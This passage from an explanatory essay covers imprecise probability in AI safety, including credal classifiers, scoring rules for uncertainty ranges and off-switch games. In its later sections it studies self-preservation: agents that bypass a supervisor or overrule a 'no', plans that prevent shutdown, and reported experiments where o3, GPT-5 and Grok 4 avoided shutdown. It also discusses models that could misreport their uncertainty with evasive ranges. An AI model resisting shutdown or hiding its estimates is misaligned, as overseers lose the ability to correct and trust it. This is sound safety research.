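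Imprecise probability is still part of the plan. Ammann wants the modelling language to handle both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty, and lists the move from probabilistic to imprecise models as one way to extend what formal methods can cover. But the first applications may have little use for it. Dalrymple's preferred demonstration was a formally verified firewall, which has to handle every possible message correctly, a worst-case requirement that doesn't involve probabilities. Combining worst-case requirements with probabilities will matter more for power grids, supply chains and medical devices, which Ammann hopes to reach as the tools mature.

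## Credal classifiers: training and rewarding systems that report a range

Experts can write a few models of a power grid by hand, but most of the probabilities an AI system uses will come from neural networks. An image classifier normally outputs one probability for each class, such as 70% cat, 20% dog and 10% fox. These numbers don't show whether the network has seen thousands of similar pictures or none. A credal classifier instead outputs a credal set, in which the probability of a cat might range from 40% to 90%.

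The simplest design starts with an ensemble, a group of networks trained on the same data from different random starting points. The usual practice is to average their outputs. A credal classifier keeps the lowest and highest probability that any of the networks gives each class, and allows every distribution within those limits. Other designs get the set in different ways:

- An interval network outputs a lower and an upper probability for each class directly.
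- A credal Bayesian network starts from several priors, updates each one and keeps all the resulting predictions.
- A relative-likelihood method, used in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026), keeps the predictions of every model that fits the training data nearly as well as the best one.
- A random-set network, which Manchingal (2025), in *Epistemic Deep Learning*, developed, can give probability to a group of classes, such as "cat or dog", without dividing it between them. Ten classes form 1,013 groups of two or more, so the network uses only a few of them.

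The training labels can be imprecise too. Suppose seven of ten people label a picture "cat", two "dog" and one "fox". A majority vote records "cat", as if all ten had agreed. Wang and Chau (2026), in *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation*, instead train on the set of all distributions that give "cat" at least 70%. One of their network's two outputs is trained to do well against the least favourable distribution in the set, the other against the most favourable, and the classifier returns everything between them. The two outputs share most of the network, so training takes little more computation than it does for an ordinary classifier.

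### Three ways to reach 50%

Suppose five networks estimate the probability that a tissue slide contains a tumour:

| Slide | Five estimates | Average | Range | Mutual information | Total distance from median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 48%, 49%, 50%, 51%, 52% | 50% | 48–52% | 0.001 | 0.06 |
| B | 5%, 10%, 50%, 90%, 95% | 50% | 5–95% | 0.50 | 1.70 |
| C | 5%, 50%, 50%, 50%, 95% | 50% | 5–95% | 0.29 | 0.90 |

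The average doesn't show that the networks agree on slide A and disagree widely on slide B. The range does, but an ordinary ensemble can show this too if it keeps the five estimates and treats them as equally likely. The last two columns give measures of disagreement that people use with ordinary ensembles. Mutual information is the entropy of the average minus the average entropy of the separate estimates, in bits.

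Slide C shows what changes when the estimates become a credal set. Its range is the same as slide B's because the range depends only on the highest and lowest estimates, but it scores as much less uncertain on both ordinary measures. Which result is right depends on why one network gave 95%. That network may have detected something the others missed, or it may just be a bad network.

No method based on disagreement can detect a mistake that all the networks share. These networks learned from the same data, so they might share a mistake about slide A, which would make its narrow range wrong.

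### Comparisons with ordinary methods

Many earlier comparisons used different networks for each method, so better networks could have explained the results. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty*, avoided this problem by building both kinds of representation from the same predictions. They used six types of ensemble and Bayesian network and trained each ten times.

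They set two tasks. In selective prediction, the system passes its most uncertain cases to a person, and the score is its accuracy on the rest, averaged over different rates of referral. In the other task, the system has to notice images unlike its training data. The score is the chance that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one, so guessing scores 0.5. These are the averages over the six types of network:

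| Test | Ordinary: mutual information | Ordinary: distance | Credal: Hartley | Credal: largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective: animals and vehicles | 0.981 | 0.982 | 0.982 | 0.982 |
| Selective: tissue slides from other hospitals | 0.964 | 0.968 | 0.968 | 0.968 |
| Unfamiliar: house numbers | 0.766 | 0.817 | 0.830 | 0.804 |
| Unfamiliar: clothing | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.880 | 0.863 |
| Unfamiliar: ships from other sources | 0.869 | 0.882 | 0.886 | 0.877 |

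The generalised Hartley measure reflects how many classes the credal set leaves open. The largest gap is the biggest difference between the upper and lower probability of any event.

On selective prediction, the best credal and ordinary measures score almost the same. On unfamiliar images, the Hartley measure always scores highest, but by a small margin. For house numbers, replacing mutual information with the distance measure raises an ordinary ensemble's score by 0.052, and switching to a credal set with the Hartley measure adds only 0.013 more. A poor measure can also erase a credal set's advantage. Wang and colleagues found that a popular one, the difference between the set's highest and lowest entropy, came last on most tests. It gives the same value to a range of 0–50% as to one of 0–100%.

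The Hartley measure also takes too much computation when there are many classes, because it has to consider every group of classes, and there are 1,024 groups for ten classes and about 10³⁰ for a hundred. The largest gap can be approximated quickly, but even the exact version does worse than the ordinary distance measure on all the unfamiliar images in the table. González-García, Chau and colleagues (2026), in *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty*, propose using half the greatest distance between any two distributions in the set. For the smallest credal set containing five networks' predictions, this takes only ten comparisons, and they report competitive results. Training takes the same amount of computation with or without a credal set, because both approaches need the same networks.

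None of this guarantees that a range contains the true probability, which nobody can observe for a single image. Conformal prediction offers a guarantee about the label instead. It sets aside some labelled examples and measures how unusual each one is, given the classifier's output. Each possible label for a new image then gets a p-value, roughly the share of those examples that are at least as unusual as the new image with that label. If the system keeps every label with a p-value above 10%, the correct label is among them at least 90% of the time.

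This guarantee holds for any classifier, provided the new images come from the same source as the examples, but it holds only on average. If rare cases make up a tenth of the total, a system could cover the correct label for 95% of common cases and only 45% of rare ones, and still reach 90% overall. The guarantee can also fail on unfamiliar data, where a supervisor most needs it.

Under mild conditions, conformal prediction is equivalent to deriving a credal set from the data and then reading the prediction from that set, as Caprio (2025) explains in *Towards cardinal uncertainty quantification in AI*. Chau, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prediction-Set Size*, use this connection to get more information from the p-values that conformal prediction assigns to labels. Suppose "cat" is the only label kept for two pictures, but the next most plausible label has a p-value of 9% for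 one and 1% for the other. The upper probability of "not a cat" is then 9% for the first picture and 1% for the second. In their experiments, such measures often ranked cases better than the number of labels kept, but whether they beat measures based on ordinary probabilities depended on the task. They also proved that for common ways of predicting a quantity, such as a price, the credal sets have the same uncertainty for every input, so they can't be used for ranking.

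### Language models

Work on language models is at an earlier stage. Manchingal adapted Llama 2 to assign probability to groups of tokens, the pieces of text it produces one at a time, and tested it on two sets of questions. But uncertainty about the next token differs from uncertainty about a claim. When asked for the capital of France, a model may split its probability between starting with "Paris" and starting with "The capital", even if every answer it would give names Paris.

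A user can also ask a model for a range. Chau and colleagues mention 2026 work by Yang and others that measures the imprecision language models express in words. The model reports this range itself, whereas an ensemble's range is calculated by its designers, so it matters whether training rewards the model for reporting honestly.

### Rewarding an honest number

The Brier score, also called the quadratic score, already rewards honesty about a single probability. Since it charges the squared distance from the truth, an agent with credence p that forecasts x expects a penalty of

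p(1 − p) + (x − p)²

The forecast affects only the second part, which is zero when x = p and positive otherwise. An agent with a credence of 0.6 expects to lose 0.24 by reporting 0.6 and 0.33 by reporting 0.9. Only the honest report minimizes the expected loss, so the score is strictly proper.

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011), in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*, tried to extend this to ranges. A natural idea is to use whichever end of the range is closer to what happened, and add a charge for width so that the agent can't always report 0–100%. For a range centred on 50%, the penalty is then the same whether or not the event happens:

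| Charge per unit of width | Exactly 50% | 40–60% | 25–75% | 0–100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.06 | **0** |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.21 | **0.19** | 0.25 |
| 1 | **0.25** | 0.36 | 0.56 | 1 |

The lowest penalty in each row is in bold. The agent knows all of these penalties in advance, so its beliefs don't affect which of the four reports it should choose. With no charge, it should report total ignorance. With a charge of 0.25, it should report 25–75% even if its honest range is 40–60% or 0–100%, and with a charge of 1, it should report exactly 50% even if it has no idea.

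A cleverer formula won't help. Seidenfeld and colleagues proved that no score rewards honest ranges strictly if:

- it is a single real number that depends only on the report and what happens
- it changes continuously with the report
- it is strictly proper for single probabilities
- the agent has no reason to insist on one report when another does at least as well whatever happens.

Suppose a report of 40–60% receives a penalty of 0.16 if the event happens. A precise forecast of 0.6 receives the same penalty if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. If the range's penalty is less than 0.36 when the event doesn't happen, an agent whose credence is exactly 0.6 should report the range instead. If the penalty is 0.36 or more, the precise forecast does at least as well in both cases, so an agent that really believes 40–60% has no reason to report it. Because the penalty for precise forecasts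 varies continuously, some precise forecast will match the range's penalty when the event happens, unless that penalty is so extreme that none can, in which case a forecast of 0 or 1 leads to the same problem.

The authors published a fuller version in 2012, and philosophers have used it against imprecise credences. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler's *Scoring imprecise credences* argues that James Joyce can't hold both that credences are rational because of their accuracy and that they should be imprecise. Miriam Schoenfield argued in 2017 that if accuracy is all that matters, no evidence can require an imprecise credence. It seems reasonable for a philosopher defending imprecise credences to reply that accuracy isn't all that matters, but someone training a model needs something to reward.

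### Ways round the theorem

Seidenfeld and colleagues get around their own result by giving up the single-number score. They use two quadratic scores, one of which adds a fixed penalty of 1 if the event doesn't happen. Under this score, a maxmin agent's worst case comes from its lowest probability for the event, so it reports that probability. The other score adds the penalty if the event does happen, which leads the agent to report its highest probability. The designer has to rank the scores and use the second only to break ties. If the designer adds them together, an agent with no idea whether the event will happen does better by reporting exactly 50%, for a total penalty of 1.5, than by reporting 0–100%, for a total penalty of 2.

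This works for an agent that already has a credal set and plans for the worst case, but it won't create a credal set in an ordinary network. Training usually adjusts a network to lower its average loss, and the fixed penalty doesn't change those adjustments because it doesn't depend on the forecast. Two outputs trained on the two scores would therefore learn the same probability.

Another approach is to ask which single forecasts the agent would accept under an ordinary score. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions*, show that the answer depends on the agent's decision rule. An agent using E-admissibility accepts exactly the probabilities in its set. A maxmin agent accepts only one forecast. Under the quadratic score, this is 50% if its range includes 50%, and otherwise the end of the range nearest 50%, so agents with ranges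 of 10–80% and 45–55% both forecast 50%. Even under E-admissibility, the score rewards a single forecast and gives the agent no incentive to list the others it would accept.

In *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025) have the person using the forecast turn the reported range into one probability by weighting its ends. This person picks the weight at random after the report, so the agent knows only how likely each weight is. Suppose the agent believes 20–60%, and the weight on the upper end is equally likely to be ¼, ½ or ¾. If the agent applies the same weights to its own beliefs, its credence will be 30%, 40% or 50%. Reporting 20–60% gives the user a probability equal to that credence whichever weight is picked. Reporting exactly 40% does so only when the weight is ½, so the average penalty under the quadratic score is 0.007 higher.

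The randomised score rewards honesty only if the agent adopts the weights the user announces when it evaluates its prospects. Suppose an agent has no idea whether the event will happen, and every weight from 0 to 1 is equally likely. An honest report of 0–100% then has an average penalty of 1/3 whether or not the event happens, while a report of exactly 50% has a penalty of 1/4. A maxmin agent that kept its full credal set would therefore report 50%, which is falsely precise.

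### Ignorance or evasion

These results matter most when a model reports its own range to a supervisor. If training penalizes wide ranges too heavily, the model learns to give exact figures it has no basis for, and if the penalty is too light, it learns to give ranges so wide that they can't be wrong. Schervish and colleagues describe a bookmaker who must post prices for a ticket that pays $1 if an event happens, when the customer already knows whether it will. The bookmaker can be sure of not losing money only by offering to buy the ticket for $0 and sell it for $1, and those prices reveal nothing about what the bookmaker believes. A model whose supervisor can check its answers is in a similar position.

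Calibration checks are also weaker for ranges. Suppose a model assigns a 90% probability to each of 1,000 proposed code changes disabling a monitoring tool, and 900 of them do. If it reports 50% each time, the mismatch with the observed 90% will show up in its record. If it reports 10–95% each time, the observed frequency falls within the range, so the supervisor can't tell from the record whether the model had a more precise estimate than it reported.

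A model that reports a range of 0–100% but makes confident choices on the same question is probably overstating its uncertainty. Limiting how many cases a model can refer to a person would encourage it to report wide ranges only when they are needed. An ensemble's range is harder to fake because the designers calculate it, rather than any single network choosing it. But it measures only disagreement between networks, and a model can be uncertain for other reasons.

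Requiring a single number also has a drawback. A supervisor who receives only "50%" for slides A and B can't tell which patient might benefit from a second look. Ordering another test for both wastes time, and ordering none could leave slide B's patient without a diagnosis that more data would have provided. This is a strong reason for a model to report more than one number, but the extra numbers need not form a range.

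For example, the supervisor could ask for the probability that a code change is harmful, and for the same probability if a sandbox test passes and if it fails. One model might give 50%, 5% and 95%, and another 50%, 50% and 50%. The test is worth running according to the first model but not the second. Each answer is a precise forecast that the quadratic score can reward, though a conditional forecast counts only if the test has the relevant result. This lets a classical agent show how far the result would move its opinion, and it avoids the theorem. But it works only for evidence that someone thinks to ask about. If neither the supervisor nor the model can name a useful test, a wide range may be the supervisor's only warning.

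## The off switch: would an agent with imprecise beliefs defer to people?

An agent can report its uncertainty honestly and still go ahead before its supervisor has answered. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when it would have a reason to wait. In their game, a robot has thought of an action and has three options:

- act without asking
- switch itself off, which is worth 0
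- propose the action and let a person either allow it or switch the robot off

The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it is uncertain about U, the action's value to that person. A person who never makes mistakes allows the action if U is positive and stops it if U is negative. Asking is therefore worth U or 0, whichever is higher, so it is never worse than acting, which is worth U, or switching off, which is worth 0.

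*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) illustrates this with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking it is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that she will agree, and the hotel is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. Rob would have a reason to ask even if it were fairly confident that Alice would like the hotel.

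Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved this for agents that maximise expected utility, but the argument also works for the maxmin rule. Asking is at least as good as the other options for every value of U, so it has at least as high an expected value under every distribution in the credal set. Its lowest expected value must then be at least as high as theirs:

min E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(min E[U], 0)

Neth points out that agents with imprecise credences sometimes avoid information, and concludes that they may not want to ask the person. But the maxmin agent that paid to keep a coin covered was avoiding evidence that left the important question open, whereas an error-free person's answer settles it. After a "no", stopping is best under every distribution in the credal set, and after a "yes", going ahead is. Information aversion therefore threatens deference only if the person sometimes answers wrongly.

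### A person who makes mistakes

Deferring to an unreliable person can be a bad idea. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

Suppose an action is worth +10 if it is good and −10 if it is harmful, and the person misjudges it 20% of the time either way. (These figures, and those in the next example, are invented for illustration and don't come from a published study.) If the chance of harm is q, acting is worth 10 − 20q and asking is worth 8 − 10q:

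| | Chance of harm 0.1 | Chance of harm 0.6 | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 8 | −2 | −2 |
| Ask | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A precise agent that puts the chance of harm at 0.1 acts without asking. In general, it bypasses the person whenever it thinks harm from the action is less likely than a mistake by the person. A maxmin agent whose estimates of the chance of harm range from 0.1 to 0.6 asks the person before acting.

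If the two agents could overrule the person, they would also respond differently to a "no". The precise agent's probability of harm would rise only to 31%, so it would still expect to gain 3.8 by acting and would ignore the person. The maxmin agent's range for that probability would become 31% to 86%, and it would stop.

This comparison favors the maxmin agent, though, because that agent acts as if the chance of harm were 0.6, while the precise agent starts from the most optimistic value in the range. A precise agent that started from the midpoint, 0.35, would also ask, because asking would be worth 4.5 and acting only 3.

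Even a very small error rate can stop a confident agent from deferring. In another of Neth's examples, Rob thinks the hotel's value to Alice is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking it without asking is worth 40, and asking a perfectly reliable Alice is worth 40.5. If her answer is misleading more than about 1.2% of the time, Rob does better by not asking. Neth adds that the off-switch game was meant to spare designers from specifying exactly what people want, but whether the agent defers depends on its prior, which may be just as hard to specify. A credal set doesn't remove this difficulty, because the designers would still have to make sure it included high enough probabilities of harm.

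### When the agent doesn't know what being off would cost

Now fix the chance of harm at 0.3, and suppose the agent has other work that stops if someone switches it off. Nobody knows how much this would cost, except that it would be between 0 and 20. The person considers only whether the action is harmful, and still gets this wrong 20% of the time. They will switch the agent off with probability 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.38, so if being off costs c, asking is worth 5 − 0.38c:

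| | Being off costs 0 | Being off costs 2 | Being off costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Ask | 5 | 4.24 | −2.6 |
| Switch off | 0 | −2 | −20 |

The maxmin agent now acts without asking, while a precise agent that expects a cost of 2 defers. But a precise agent would also act without asking if it expected a cost above about 2.6.

The result would be the same if the person always judged the action correctly but still ignored the loss from switching the agent off. Asking would then have a worst-case value of 7 − 0.3 × 20 = 1, which is still below 4. The original guarantee returns only if the person also knows that loss and takes it into account.

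The maxmin agent chose the option whose value depended less on what it didn't know, which was asking in the first example and acting in the second. Designers who want a cautious agent to defer should therefore limit the loss from shutdown and make its consequences predictable, for example by having a backup system ready to take over the agent's other work. If the backup guaranteed a loss of no more than 2 from being off, the maxmin agent would ask.

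Precise beliefs don't guarantee deference either, even if the person is rational and wants the same things as the agent. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that an agent may avoid shutdown if it and the person have different information, and that some simple measures that ought to help can make this worse.

### Using indecision as a reason to ask

The maxmin rule ranks every pair of options, but an agent that follows maximality has no preference between two options when each is better under some distribution in its credal set. In the first example, acting is better by 1 if the chance of harm is 0.1, and asking is better by 4 if it is 0.6, so the agent has no preference. It still wouldn't have one if acting earned a bonus of 0.5.

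Such gaps can come from an agent's utilities as well as its beliefs. In *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, Nau (2006) dropped the completeness axiom from a standard theory and found that a set of expected-utility functions then represents the agent's preferences. The functions can differ in their probabilities, utilities or both. In Hill's *Incomplete preferences and confidence* (2016), a gap appears when the agent's confidence in its beliefs is too low for the stakes.

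An agent whose beliefs don't settle whether acting or asking is better still has to do something, and its designers could tell it to ask. It would then defer in both of the examples above, although in the second this could be 6.6 worse than acting. It would still act without asking if its whole range for the chance of harm were below 0.2. With Hill's approach, it would ask more often when more was at stake, which seems sensible.

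The people who train an agent have gaps in their preferences too. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) note that developers usually train language models on forced choices between two answers. Someone who can't compare the answers may pick one today and the other tomorrow. An agent that assumes everyone has complete preferences will see the change as a mistake, and an agent that thinks people often make mistakes has less reason to defer to them.

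### Gaps between short and long lives

The philosopher Elliott Thornley uses preference gaps differently in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025). His agent has preferences between possible "lives" of the same length, but never between lives of different lengths. Having no preference means that it chooses between them at random, however much better one life is than the other. The agent's beliefs can be completely precise.

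An agent that was merely indifferent between a short life and a long one would not be safe, because a slight improvement to the long life would give it a reason to resist shutdown. An agent with a preferential gap between the two would still prefer neither after any improvement to one of them. Given some further conditions, Thornley proves that such an agent will be neutral, meaning roughly that it ignores how its actions affect the timing of shutdown and otherwise maximises expected utility.

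For example, suppose there is an even chance that people will shut an agent down after a day, and that otherwise it will run for a week. It will achieve 2 in a day or 10 in a week, for an average of 6. It can give up 1 to reduce the chance of early shutdown to 10%. An ordinary agent does this, because its average rises to 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.2. A neutral agent doesn't, because it would achieve 1 less whether it ran for a day or a week. This is true even if its only goal is to make paperclips, so Thornley thinks neutrality could protect people when attempts to give an agent the right goals have failed. A neutral agent should also be less likely to bypass a person merely because it doesn't know how much it would lose if it were shut down.

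To train an agent this way, researchers reduce its reward when it repeatedly chooses lives of the same length, and they hide its earlier choices from it, so its best strategy is to choose at random. *Towards shutdownable agents generalizing stochastic choice* reports results for two small language models. In tests where the models could give up points to delay shutdown, training reduced the average probability that they would do so from 62% to 30% for Qwen3-8B and from 42% to 23% for Llama-3.1-8B. Before training, this was each model's most likely choice on more than half of the test questions, and afterwards it almost never was. This is encouraging for a first test, but the models were answering multiple-choice questions about points, and a 30% chance of interfering would be far too high in a real system.

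Neutrality can also make an agent miss out on large gains. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes an agent that can collect coins for two steps or press a button and continue for five. A neutral agent presses the button half the time, even if the longer run would earn far more, so there is no limit to how much it can miss out on. The training experiments don't count this loss, because they score an agent only against the best it could have done in a run of the same length.

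Thorstad also doubts that the need for neutrality is well established. In an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, when a shutdown would have interrupted their task, the OpenAI models o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided it at least 88% of the time. Telling them to allow the shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Clear instructions may therefore be enough for some models, but Grok 4's result is a good reason not to rely on instructions alone.

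Benavoli and colleagues prefer to give a shutdown instruction absolute priority over the agent's task, so that no amount of success at the task could justify disobeying it. This would prevent the agent from disobeying to get more coins. But taken literally, absolute priority would also make the agent abandon its task for the slightest increase in the probability that it obeyed.

### Would the gaps last?

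John Wentworth and David Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that an agent with gaps in its preferences has a reason to get rid of them. Their example is a pair of friends who share a pizza and accept a trade only if both prefer it. Both like pepperoni better than mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with either. Suppose a coin flip decides whether they start with mushroom and are offered anchovy, or start with anchovy and are offered pepperoni. One friend or the other vetoes each trade, so they end up with mushroom half the time and anchovy half the time. If they had agreed in advance to accept whichever trade they were offered, they would have had anchovy half the time and pepperoni half the time, which both prefer.

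If mushroom stands for a worse short life, pepperoni for a better short life, and anchovy for a long life, the agent gains by acting as if it ranked the better short life first, the long life second, and the worse short life third. It would then care about when it shut down. Wentworth and Lorell add that a designer or the training process might fill the gaps in the agent's preferences for the same reason.

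Sami Petersen replied in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* that the agent can avoid such losses without filling the gaps in its preferences. It should compare complete plans, reject any that is worse than another available plan, and choose freely among the rest. In the pizza example, this rules out refusing both trades but permits accepting either one or both, so the agent still has no fixed ranking of anchovy against the other toppings. Petersen proves that an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. Unforeseen options may close some gaps in practice, but never all of them. The proofs assume precise beliefs, so they don't cover an agent that also has a credal set. The rule works because the agent considers the whole sequence of choices, which is also how resolute choice can protect an agent facing Elga's two bets.

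Wentworth was not persuaded, because once the agent has chosen a plan, it behaves as if its preferences were complete, and the plan might include preventing anyone from pressing the shutdown button. The agent's actions matter more for safety than the other plans it would have been willing to choose. Petersen agreed that preference gaps are not enough and that Thornley's other conditions have to rule out such plans.

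Thornley answers in *What's hard about the shutdown problem* that the agent already prefers not to resist. Filling a gap can create a new preference, but it can't reverse an existing one. This is a good answer if resisting shutdown makes the agent worse off at every length of life, as in the example where it had to pay 1. If the agent loses nothing by resisting, it has no such preference. The trained Qwen model was close to indifferent when it could delay shutdown without losing anything, and it favoured delaying when that also improved its score at every length. Anyone relying on neutrality would therefore also need monitoring and access controls that make the agent worse off if it resists.
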